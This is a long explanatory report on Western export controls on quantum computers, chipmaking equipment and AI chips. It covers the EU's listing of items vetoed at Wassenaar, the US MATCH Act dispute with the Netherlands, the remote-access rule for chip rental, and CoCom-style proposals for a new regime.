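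The EU list binds all 27 member states, 26 of which belong to Wassenaar. Those 26, together with the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States and Japan, bring the total to at least 30 of Wassenaar's 42 members that control quantum computers, although Wassenaar itself could not adopt the control. The EU-wide rule came a little over 21 months after France's decision. Ordinary additions to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, so acting outside the regime was not obviously slower, although a fair comparison would also count the earlier years of drafting.

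The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) reports on an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, that describes national export controls on quantum technology as largely harmonised but legally separate. Each government can therefore change or drop its own controls without asking the others.

### The US licence exception

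The United States gave other governments a commercial reason to match its controls. On 6 September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring licences to export a group of advanced technologies. The rule included a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, for exports to countries with equivalent controls.

The exception applies item by item. Suppose one partner controls both quantum computers and industrial 3D printers, while another controls only quantum computers. An American firm can send a quantum computer to either country without applying for a licence, but it must apply for one to send a printer to the second. If the second country later adds printers to its list, it can ask the US government to extend the exception to them.

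CSIS counted 24 technologies under the scheme and eleven countries that qualified for at least some of them: Japan, Australia and nine in Europe. Some countries had announced matching controls but not yet brought them into force. Canada was not among the eleven, probably because most American dual-use goods can already go there without a licence. South Korea's absence mattered more because it is a leading chipmaker. It had joined the coalition against Russia, but its firms did not receive the exemption when the scheme began.

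The 2022 coalition had used a similar incentive. Firms were exempt from an extraterritorial American rule if their governments matched the controls on Russia, and firms got easier access to American goods if their governments matched the 2024 controls. Governments didn't have to negotiate a treaty or found an organisation, and they could join for one technology without accepting the rest. Experts cited by CSIS regard the arrangement as a multilateral regime in practice and expect export controls to develop this way.

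The regime is lopsided, however, because the United States alone decides whose controls count as equivalent. The exception also works only if officials know which companies and countries make the relevant technology. CSIS warns that officials with outdated information could leave out an important supplier. If partners do not adopt matching rules, the United States may go back to applying its own rules to their firms, as it has done with some chipmaking equipment.

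### How the EU changed its common list

National lists leave a gap in the EU because goods move freely between its member states. If France controls a machine and a neighbour doesn't, a trader can move the machine to the neighbour and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, gave this as a reason for a single EU list.

Under EU law, governments notify the European Commission of their national control lists, and the Commission publishes them together. A member state may then require a licence for an item on another member's list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). But each government decides whether to use this power, so a trader may still be able to export the item from a member state that doesn't require a licence.

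Before the EU revised its dual-use regulation in 2021, the Commission and the European Parliament proposed giving EU institutions a larger role. One dispute was over whether the EU could list items that the regimes had not agreed. Member states opposed many of these proposals, as SIPRI recounts, because they were reluctant to give up control over a policy so close to national security.

After Russia's veto, the European Commission published a white paper in January 2024 calling for a way to add items that most regime members supported but a few had blocked. It pointed to its existing power under Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*. That May, EU ministers suggested considering a new law instead, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The Commission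 eventually used Article 17(1).

Article 17(1) lets the European Commission amend the common list to reflect commitments that member states "have accepted as members" of the regimes, but Wassenaar had never adopted the blocked items. On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these statements as sufficient to amend the list.

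An exporter could challenge this reasoning by arguing that a proposal Russia vetoed never became a Wassenaar commitment, and that 27 governments cannot create one by announcing it among themselves. The reasoning is harder to apply to Cyprus, which belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar and so cannot have accepted anything as a member. The governments may have included the word "also" in their statement to cover this case.

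The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then had two months to object, and the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 November, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. It took effect the next day. The items that the regimes had not agreed on have their own "500" series of entry numbers. *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes these entries as the first of their kind. The items include quantum computers, the special cooling systems many of them need, and lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon.

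According to the parliamentary briefing, many experts saw the update as consolidating EU power, but the Commission takes a narrower view of its authority. It maintains that it cannot adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, except on cyber-surveillance items, because the member states hold the regime memberships. On that view, the Commission only turned the governments' joint decision into law. National authorities still decide on individual licences.

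In this procedure, the Commission relied on acceptance by all 27 EU governments. If it needs unanimity each time, one member could keep a new item off the common list, as Russia can at Wassenaar. The other governments could then use their own national lists, but the gaps in the internal market would return.

The EU has used this method twice so far. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the Commission announced another update on 14 September 2026, again based partly on extra commitments that member states had accepted within Wassenaar. The update took effect on 20 November. According to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the customs software company AEB, the "500" series now includes machines that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals used in chips, and more equipment for extreme ultraviolet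 lithography, the technique used to make the most advanced chips. The Commission also expanded the entry on integrated circuits, after adding some advanced computing chips to the list in 2025.

### Where matching controls fall short

Governments do not all have the same legal powers. Many base their export laws on the Wassenaar list, and those that can normally add only what the regime has agreed may need new legislation to do more. Even within the EU, national rules on unlisted goods vary. According to a table in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), Austria, Italy and Sweden require a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter has grounds to suspect a forbidden use, such as a weapons programme, while France, Germany and the Netherlands don't.

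States' control lists can also diverge. Table.Media's *Fragmented EU export control regime hinders companies* (2024) reported that EU states were revising their lists without much coordination in March 2024. More than half of EU member states still had extra controls in 2025, and the Commission warned of an incoherent patchwork that encourages traders to look for the laxest country. Some countries qualified for the US licence exception for only part of the list, which suggests that coverage also differed outside the EU. Small firms may find such differences harder to handle than a strict common rule. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU complained that conflicting national rules cause trouble for smaller companies, and the German engineering association VDMA urged Wassenaar members to implement the discussed controls whether or not Russia vetoed them.

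States find it harder to share information about refused licences than to adopt the same control text. Suppose Japan refuses to license the sale of a cooling system for quantum computers to a suspicious buyer, who then approaches a British supplier. Wassenaar's reporting duties cover only items on the Wassenaar list, so British officials may not know about Japan's decision. EU governments must check one another's refusals before they approve a sale, so the common EU list restores information sharing among them, but not between Japan and Britain.

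A common entry would also have given outsiders one text to copy. The EU list might partly serve that purpose, because the EU has already helped spread the regimes' lists internationally by adopting them. A government in Asia that wanted to follow the new controls could copy the EU entry on quantum computers without waiting for Wassenaar. But the rule would be harder to defend diplomatically, because the government couldn't present it as the agreed standard of a group that includes India, South Africa and Russia.

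### Wassenaar as a drafting room

SIPRI argues that Wassenaar is still valuable when Russia blocks a decision, because governments can work out controls there that they later adopt elsewhere. It cites the discussions on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing. It also notes that proposals for alternative arrangements have gained little support, and warns that adopting controls outside the regimes disrupts the methods they developed over decades for assessing technologies and exchanging information.

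The matching quantum thresholds support this view, but they do not prove that the experts needed Wassenaar to agree on them. The experts could have met elsewhere, and the 2022 coalition put its controls together outside Wassenaar. Meeting at Wassenaar also has a drawback, since Russia can see from the proposals which technologies the others consider most sensitive.

The EU has a more specific reason to preserve Wassenaar. The Commission's power under Article 17(1) depends on commitments that governments have accepted as regime members. If the EU's members left Wassenaar without joining a recognised successor, the Commission would lose the legal basis it used to control the blocked items in 2025 and 2026. It would then have to ask the member states for the independent listing power they resisted giving it before 2021.

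Since March 2025, the US Department of Commerce has reportedly limited travel to Wassenaar meetings and staff contacts with foreign governments. These limits affect informal drafting more than formal votes, because American officials can join a consensus by not objecting but cannot help set a technical threshold if they are absent from the discussion.

The work continued after March 2025. Wassenaar revised its list that December, and the EU had further commitments to include in its 2026 update. Some of those texts may date from before the American restrictions, so the effect on new proposals could take several years to appear. The lists could also diverge. If European governments adopt entries that American experts did not help to write, and Washington does not copy them, the 2024 licence exception will give other countries no reason to adopt them, because it rewards only controls that match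 those of the United States.

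## What happens when a few supplier states must agree?

Governments that copy a blocked Wassenaar entry into national law depend on many others to do the same. Controls on chipmaking equipment depend on far fewer governments, because companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the machines that an advanced chip factory needs. China, the main target, has no say in what these three governments decide, but they have still disagreed since 2022 about how much to withhold. By December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a law that would apply American controls to Dutch and Japanese machines if the Netherlands and Japan did not tighten their own.

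### Who makes the machines

A factory builds a chip in layers, repeating a few operations many times on each silicon wafer. The same few firms lead in most of these operations.

| Operation | What the machine does | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern with light | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan) for older types |
| Deposition | Lays down thin films of material | Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) |
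| Etching | Removes material to leave the pattern | Lam Research and Applied Materials (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Inspection | Finds defects and measures tiny features | KLA (United States); Lasertec and Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) |

Lithography is the most concentrated of these markets. ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that cutting-edge AI chips require, according to CSIS's early 2025 study *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. ASML also leads the market for deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, but Nikon sells them too. These machines use an older technique that shines light through a film of water to print finer patterns than dry machines can.

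Outside lithography, a Chinese buyer has more choice of supplier, though mostly within the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If Applied Materials refuses an order for deposition tools, Tokyo Electron may be able to fill it, so a ban on those tools would need Washington and Tokyo to act together, whereas the Dutch government could cut off EUV lithography by itself. CSIS also lists Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as controlling chokepoints in the wider chip industry, so a control that also covers components needs a larger coalition.

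### Three sets of controls

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to high-end AI chips and to the equipment for making advanced chips. It acted alone, and a US official told Reuters that the controls would lose effectiveness over time unless other countries joined. The controls also still allowed the American chip designer Nvidia to sell slightly slower processors to China. A year later, the Commerce Department tightened the rules because those processors were nearly as useful for training AI models.

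American rules restrict sales of listed chips and machines, as well as sales to companies on a register called the Entity List. They also cover unlisted goods if the buyer will use them to make advanced chips. US citizens and companies need a licence for any activity that supports such production in China, including repairing a machine that contains nothing American.

The Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023, reportedly under a deal with Washington. In June the Dutch government issued a regulation requiring licences for equipment it had not previously controlled, including ASML's more advanced immersion machines. It relied on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to add 23 types of equipment to its export controls, including tools for cleaning, deposition, lithography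 and inspection.

The American, Dutch and Japanese rules overlapped but did not match. The Dutch and Japanese rules required a licence mainly when the machine was on a list, while the American rules could also require one because of the buyer, the purpose or the nationality of the repair engineer. An American supplier might therefore need permission to send an ordinary spare part to an advanced Chinese factory when a Japanese competitor did not.

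Part of the difference is legal. According to CSIS, EU governments have no general power to restrict exports to a named company and must use sanctions instead. All 27 governments must agree to EU sanctions, so a state with large sales to China could block them, much as Russia can block a Wassenaar entry. Japan keeps a list of restricted buyers, but it covers only those involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

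CSIS, however, considers weak legal powers only part of the explanation, because the allies could have listed more machines than they did. It attributes the rest to enforcement capacity and willingness to act. The Dutch government has shown some willingness. It has tightened its controls several times since 2023, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026).

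### American reach over foreign machines

Washington can put pressure on reluctant allies through extraterritorial controls, mainly the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended this rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip. It counted chips made on American equipment as American, which CSIS says covers effectively every chip in the world. Since modern chipmaking machines are full of electronics, the rule could cover almost all of them.

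But the department exempted machines from the Netherlands, Japan and several other countries whose governments could impose their own controls. It did not exempt machines from South Korea or Taiwan. The arrangement resembled the licence exception for quantum computers and other items that Washington had introduced three months earlier. The Dutch and Japanese governments kept control of their own licensing, but knew the United States could withdraw the exemption.

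The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made this pressure explicit policy. It called for plurilateral controls on the whole AI technology stack (chips, machines, software and models) and advised against relying only on multilateral treaty bodies. Under the plan, allies were to adopt American controls and not "backfill", that is, sell China what American firms no longer could. The plan recommended using the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs against allies that did. It also proposed controls on the components of chipmaking machines, many of which neither the United States nor its allies restricted.

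### The MATCH Act

Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, then tried to turn the threat into a legal duty by introducing the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, on 2 April 2026. According to the Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), the bill would ban sales of "chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines that China cannot make for itself, to anywhere in China and other countries of concern. This would include at least immersion lithography tools and the cryogenic etching tools that carve deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. The bill would also cut off exports, servicing and technical support to every factory run by five Chinese chipmakers: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls before the Commerce Department imposed American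 ones.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version that month by 36 votes to 8, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026). The text before the committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gave allies more time.

| Days after enactment | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | US agencies open talks with every allied country that makes chokepoint equipment |
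| 90 | The agencies complete their first review of which machines and Chinese factories to cover |
| 120 | They report to Congress on the talks and name the allies that have not acted |
| 240 | They certify that all these allies have matching controls, or list those that don't |
| 300 | The latest possible deadline, if the Commerce Department uses its single extension |

To pass, an ally would need controls on chokepoint equipment that apply to all of China instead of selected buyers. It would also need to require licences for goods going to the most important Chinese chip factories, and to refuse those licences by default. Under the text, other measures with "the same practical effect" would also count. A government that cannot legally single out a Chinese company could therefore require a licence for every export of a machine and then refuse the Chinese applications.

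If an ally failed to comply, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls but could choose how. It could claim jurisdiction over the foreign machines, restrict the American components inside them or withdraw existing exemptions. It would also have to require a licence for servicing equipment at the Chinese factories in question. The department could lift the controls once the ally complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules or applied them more leniently. The Act would expire after five years.

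The version that Congress was negotiating in November and December again set a 150-day deadline, according to press reports. If the president signed it on 20 December 2026, allies would have until 19 May 2027. The EU would struggle to act that fast as a bloc. In 2025, its common list took effect 176 days after the member states told the Commission which extra items they all accepted. The Netherlands could act sooner under its national powers, as it did in 2023.

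### The sponsors' case

The bill's supporters want to close two gaps. The first is that many American restrictions apply only to named buyers. Ricketts argues that Beijing easily gets round this "patchwork" with front companies. Under a countrywide ban, officials would not have to work out who really owns a factory or whether it will use a machine for older or newer chips.

The other gap is between American and allied rules. Dutch and Japanese firms can sell and repair equipment that American firms cannot, so China still gets much of what it needs while American companies lose the business. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose endorsement appears in the senators' announcement, says chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second-largest Japanese one and the third-largest American one. These rankings suggest how much trade the present rules allow,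 and they explain why the allies resist tightening them.

Supporters see the machines as a better target than the chips because a country that buys the machines can make its own chips for years. Kim warned that controls on advanced chips would not be enough if China gained the means to produce them. McGuire adds that advanced chips are among the few things China struggles to manufacture, and that it cannot make them without American and allied equipment.

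The sponsors also deny that they are bypassing diplomacy. Talks come first under the bill, and Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called it prudent to work with allies before imposing extraterritorial controls. A deadline backed by American controls may help in such talks because a supplier would gain much less from holding out. It could even help a Dutch minister who favours tighter rules but has to explain the lost sales at home.

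### The Dutch case

The Dutch government's first objection is about who decides export policy. On 26 November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and said, "We will not simply be told what to do", as Stan reports. If Congress passed the Act, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it. Sjoerdsma regards export policy as a national security matter on which the Netherlands should make its own decisions, according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) by Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. The House text gives this objection some force, because US officials would judge both the wording of Dutch law and how Dutch officials handled individual licences.

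The economic objection is mainly about ASML. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, and it sold €11.66 billion of goods and services in the third quarter. At that rate, a year's sales to China would be about €9.3 billion, so the estimate seems to be based on ASML losing most of its Chinese business.

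Servicing is a large part of what is at stake. ASML's division for installed machines earned €3.29 billion worldwide in the third quarter, about 28% of the company's sales. Faisal cites an estimate from the consultancy CTS that Chinese factories have 343 of ASML's immersion machines. A ban on new sales would leave those machines running, but without repairs and software updates they would gradually fail. The servicing rules could therefore hurt China sooner than the sales ban.

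The Dutch also argue that the bill would defeat its own purpose. Prime Minister Rob Jetten said that lithography is one of the few technologies for which both the United States and China depend on Europe, and that it would not serve American interests if ASML lost market share. Members of the Dutch parliament warned Congress in a letter that Washington could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML expects a blockade to speed up China's development of its own machines, according to the Chinese news portal Phoenix's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

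ASML has an obvious commercial interest in this prediction, though it is plausible. China already had strong reasons to develop its own equipment, because it has never been able to buy EUV machines and has faced broad American controls since 2022. It is less clear how much the new Act would add to those reasons. An estimate of how many years China would need to replace immersion machines would be more useful, but neither side has offered a convincing one.

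Some critics, including James Lewis of the think tank CEPA, doubt that the bill would work even as a bargaining tool. Lewis points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement took almost three years to negotiate, while the bill allows 150 days. Europe's main security problem is Russia, and he thinks European governments will not respond well to threats from an administration that has disparaged NATO and seems accommodating towards Moscow. He also questions the bill's goal, because chips a decade behind the leading edge are good enough for modern weapons. That is a fair objection to the military argument for the bill, but it applies less to the AI argument, because training the most capable models takes very large numbers of advanced chips.

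### The bill in December 2026

The sponsors attached the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Two other bills were attached with it: the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which would require firms to track advanced chips after export. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a July news item, reported that all three would be in an amendment to the Senate's version.

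In late August the White House still opposed the bills, Semafor reported. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defence bill. Negotiators had also softened the servicing provisions, so that ASML would need an American licence to maintain restricted machines in China instead of being banned outright from doing so.

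As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, and negotiators hoped to finish by 20 December. The Dutch government was trying to get the MATCH Act removed from the bill, with support from Germany, France and the European Commission, and Jetten planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. In 2025, another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped late from that year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

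### Renting chips abroad

The United States needs allies less when it restricts AI chip exports, because American firms design most of the advanced chips. It can set conditions for buyers almost anywhere, and has tried to use them to stop Chinese companies that cannot import the chips from renting time on them in other countries' data centres.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a foreign subsidiary of such a company. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest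 products.

The duty continues after the sale. Suppose a data centre in France buys American chips for European customers and two years later signs a large contract with a firm from Beijing. Its operator would need an American licence, although the chips are already in France and the French government may have no objection. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future exports.

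The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because the department considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for permission to import chips that an American competitor can install in the same city without a licence.

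None of these countries had to agree to the rule. It was already in force when the department's 60-day public comment period began. The department also warned that it would monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Although the licensing duties fall on companies, the warning pressures governments to police compliance.

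The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled the weights of some AI models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Commerce Department never enforced it and had announced its withdrawal in May 2025. The new rule requires licences for fewer destinations but closer checks on who uses the chips. That makes it harder to enforce, because officials and data centre operators have to find out who is behind each large customer.

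### Blocking power without a vote

Malta can veto a decision at Wassenaar but has no advanced lithography machines to withhold from China. In a coalition of equipment suppliers, the power to block comes from market position. The Dutch government could block a tighter control on immersion machines by continuing to license their sale, and other governments, even acting together, could not easily make up for its refusal to join. A Dutch refusal would do less damage to a control on deposition tools, because American and Japanese firms hold much of that market.

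Washington can use extraterritorial controls to override such a refusal, but only as long as ASML depends on American components and technology. Frequent use of these controls gives foreign firms a reason to look for other suppliers. The United States would also find it harder to detect violations in the Netherlands without help from Dutch officials, and the Dutch government has already said it will ask Washington not to enforce the MATCH Act.

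The United States can weaken the coalition too. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, notes that the Trump administration loosened some of its restrictions while Congress was trying to tighten them, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. An ally asked to give up billions in equipment sales to China can reasonably object when the United States permits sales of advanced chips there.

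A state with this much blocking power can also ask for something in return for its agreement. The House version of the MATCH Act would require US agencies to tell Congress what additional incentives allies would need to adopt the controls, so its drafters evidently thought threats might not be enough. Lewis's argument about European priorities suggests one possible trade, in which Washington takes a firmer line on Russia and European governments restrict more equipment sales to China. The bill offers allies little beyond relief from the controls it threatens to impose.

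## Could a new permanent regime be built without the rival?

The controls on chipmaking machines depend on understandings that the United States, Japan or the Netherlands could abandon at any time. A permanent regime would give these countries a common list of controlled items and an agreed way to revise it. The Western allies ran such a regime without their main rival for more than four decades. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted exports of weapons and advanced technology to the Soviet bloc until CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994.

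### A veto that stopped sales

The United States and its European allies set up CoCom in 1949, without a treaty. It met in Paris and eventually had 17 members, made up of Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The members kept three lists, for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and changed them only by unanimous agreement.

Members could still sell listed items to the Soviet bloc, but they needed an exception for most of the sensitive ones. If a French firm wanted to sell a listed machine tool to a factory in Poland, the French government had to submit the case to the committee, and the sale could go ahead only if none of the other 16 members objected.

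CoCom required every member to agree before a listed item could be exported, so one objection could stop an export. Wassenaar also works by unanimity, but there one objection stops a new control, and each government decides for itself whether to allow a sale.

CoCom's rule was strict only for goods already on the lists. Any member could keep a new item off, and the allies often disagreed with Washington about how long the lists should be. The members shortened the lists in 1954 under British pressure. In 1957 Britain announced that it would no longer apply the committee's tougher controls on exports to China, and other members followed.

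The United States had leverage of its own. According to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, the Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end "all military, economic, or financial assistance" to any country that let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc. In practice, presidents granted allies waivers instead of cutting off their aid.

### What CoCom achieved

The best-known breach involved submarine propellers. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. The Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg supplied the electronic controllers. The export papers described a simpler machine that did not need CoCom's approval. A whistleblower alerted the committee in 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted the company's denials, and the affair became public only in 1987.

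American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, although the Soviet navy had begun quieting its submarines before the machines arrived. CoCom itself could not punish anyone. The US Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and Japan tightened its export law. CoCom's exceptions procedure depended on honest paperwork and on each government checking its own firms, and the procedure of any successor would too.

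Researchers have never agreed on how much the embargo hurt the Soviet Union. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded in *Western Economic Warfare 1947–1967* (1968) that it had done little to hold back Soviet growth. Michael Mastanduno's history of the committee, *Economic Containment* (1992), distinguishes broad economic warfare, which the allies soon gave up, from a narrower embargo on militarily useful technology, which they kept up for decades. Discipline weakened in the 1970s, when Washington sought many exceptions for its own exporters. Soviet computers fell years behind Western ones, which suggests that the narrow embargo had some effect, but central planning also held the industry back, and the two causes are hard to separate.

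The controls were expensive for the countries that imposed them. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that national security controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. The panel wanted a shorter control list that all the allies enforced properly.

When the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom lost the target that had held it together. Its members wanted Russia and other former adversaries to join its successor, Wassenaar, but a veto over individual sales would have let Moscow block an American arms deal with Saudi Arabia. Several European governments also no longer wanted to give Washington a veto over their exports. Wassenaar's founders therefore let each member decide on its own sales and asked members only to report certain sales and refusals.

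CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, from late 2022, gives an example of what national discretion can lead to. In the 1990s China launched Project 909 to develop its own chip industry. Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive equipment while American regulators were still discussing whether to license sales by American firms.

### Plans for a successor

Russia's invasion of Ukraine revived interest in a regime of like-minded suppliers. In May 2022 two American export control specialists proposed a fifth regime of advanced democracies to work alongside the existing four. It would adopt controls that Russia was blocking and address problems outside the older regimes' mandates, including China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies and the use of commercial products to abuse human rights.

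Members would need laws that let them control unlisted goods and single out particular countries and buyers. In return, most American extraterritorial controls would not apply to their exports, and trade among them would become easier. The plan recommended a gradual start. Members could first put their existing controls on Russia into a joint document, then restrict unlisted goods destined for military users in countries under arms embargoes.

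CSIS's proposal followed the American chip controls of October 2022 and aimed more directly at China's advanced chip industry. It called for a coalition broader than Wassenaar that would include Singapore, Israel and Taiwan. Members would agree on a list of advanced technologies, share information, notify one another before exporting, and jointly check who was using the goods. Advance notice is weaker than CoCom's veto, but it would give other governments time to object before a machine was exported.

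The July 2026 plan in Just Security is much narrower. Its "CoCom 2.0" would start by controlling chipmaking equipment and would have six initial members: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It could later extend to the rest of the chip supply chain. The STRIDE Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would require the State Department to seek common objectives with allies, including on chemicals and gases that US rules do not fully cover. Just Security presents this bill as an incentive to cooperate and the MATCH Act as a source of pressure.

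| Proposal | Members | Main purpose | Decision rule | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth regime, May 2022 | Advanced democracies | Blocked controls, plus economic security and human rights | No voting rule | A main concern, alongside Russia |
| CSIS, late 2022 | Wassenaar allies plus Singapore, Israel and Taiwan | Advanced chips and the equipment to make them | None stated | Named as the target |
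| Just Security, July 2026 | Six chip equipment suppliers | Chipmaking equipment, then the wider supply chain | None stated | Named as the target |

The gap in the fourth column matters because excluding Russia and China would not end vetoes. If the six suppliers had to agree unanimously on each new entry, the Netherlands could block a control on immersion lithography as easily as Russia can at Wassenaar. Majority voting would remove that formal veto, but a government that lost a vote on its most valuable export might leave.

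One compromise would be to add items by a large majority and review individual sales as CoCom did. The United States might like that less than American analysts suppose. Under a CoCom-style procedure covering chips, the Dutch government could have objected to Nvidia's H200 sales to China. A Dutch minister who resents being told what to do might find the regime more attractive because it would also restrain the Americans.

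### Why governments have held back

Many countries' export laws rest on the existing regimes' lists, so a new regime's decisions would not take effect automatically. This would be especially difficult for the EU because the Commission's power to add items depends on commitments that member states accept as regime members. Only two of the six countries in Just Security's plan belong to the EU, and a promise by two governments could hardly count as a commitment by all 27. Even without this problem, the EU takes about a year to update its control list, according to CEPA's *Export Controls*.

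These legal obstacles would probably slow a new regime more than stop it, since the 2022 coalition and the Dutch controls showed that governments can act outside the regimes. But delay can weaken controls. According to Just Security, the Netherlands announced a deal with Washington and Tokyo in 2023 but did not require licenses for older immersion machines until September 2024. Chinese firms stockpiled the machines and used them to make more advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes. Negotiating Wassenaar took almost three years. If negotiators took that long over a new regime and published the proposed list at the start, buyers would have plenty of time to stockpile.

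A secretariat would not have to cost much, since CoCom managed with a small one. A serious regime would need more licensing officers, engineers who understand the products and investigators who can trace them. Relative to their size, most allies have fewer of these specialists than the United States, and the same people would also have to keep staffing the four older regimes.

The proposals have found few supporters, as SIPRI observed, and four years after the first one no government has founded a new regime. This suggests that governments can get much of what they want through matching national lists and separate deals, though it doesn't prove that a new regime would fail. In its trade agreement with Taiwan, for example, the United States offered better market access, and Taiwan agreed to write the American Foreign Direct Product Rule into its own regulations. The United States got the alignment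 it wanted without submitting its own exports to anyone's review.

Governments are reluctant to name China, too. CoCom's members did not need to explain whom they were controlling. A successor aimed at China would have to drop Wassenaar's promise not to target any state. Its members would also have to agree on China as the target, which is harder than agreeing on Russia was in 2022, just after it had invaded a neighbour. China is a major customer of most of the countries whose help the United States needs. The drafting of the newest American-led coalition shows how far governments will go to avoid naming China.

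### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure AI supply chains, in December 2025. Seven countries signed its founding declaration on 12 December: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The signatories endorse cooperation on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models. They also promise to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies, wording that does not require any government to change its policy. MDDI (2025), Singapore's digital development ministry, described the declaration as non-binding.

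NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* contains a noticeably harsher version of the Pax Silica Declaration than the one Australia's Department of Industry published as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

| Version in NE Global | Version from Australia's Department of Industry |
|---|---|
| Reducing "coercive dependencies" | Reducing "excessive dependencies" |
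| "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Protection from control "by countries or entities of concern" | Protection from "undue access, influence, or control", by nobody in particular |
| Non-market practices "of third countries" | Non-market practices |
| To build "only trusted information networks" | To build "trusted information networks" |

Almost the same softer wording also appears in the text Japan's foreign ministry attached to its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The harsher text was probably an earlier American draft. If so, the other governments would not sign a document that referred even indirectly to China, although it committed them to very little.

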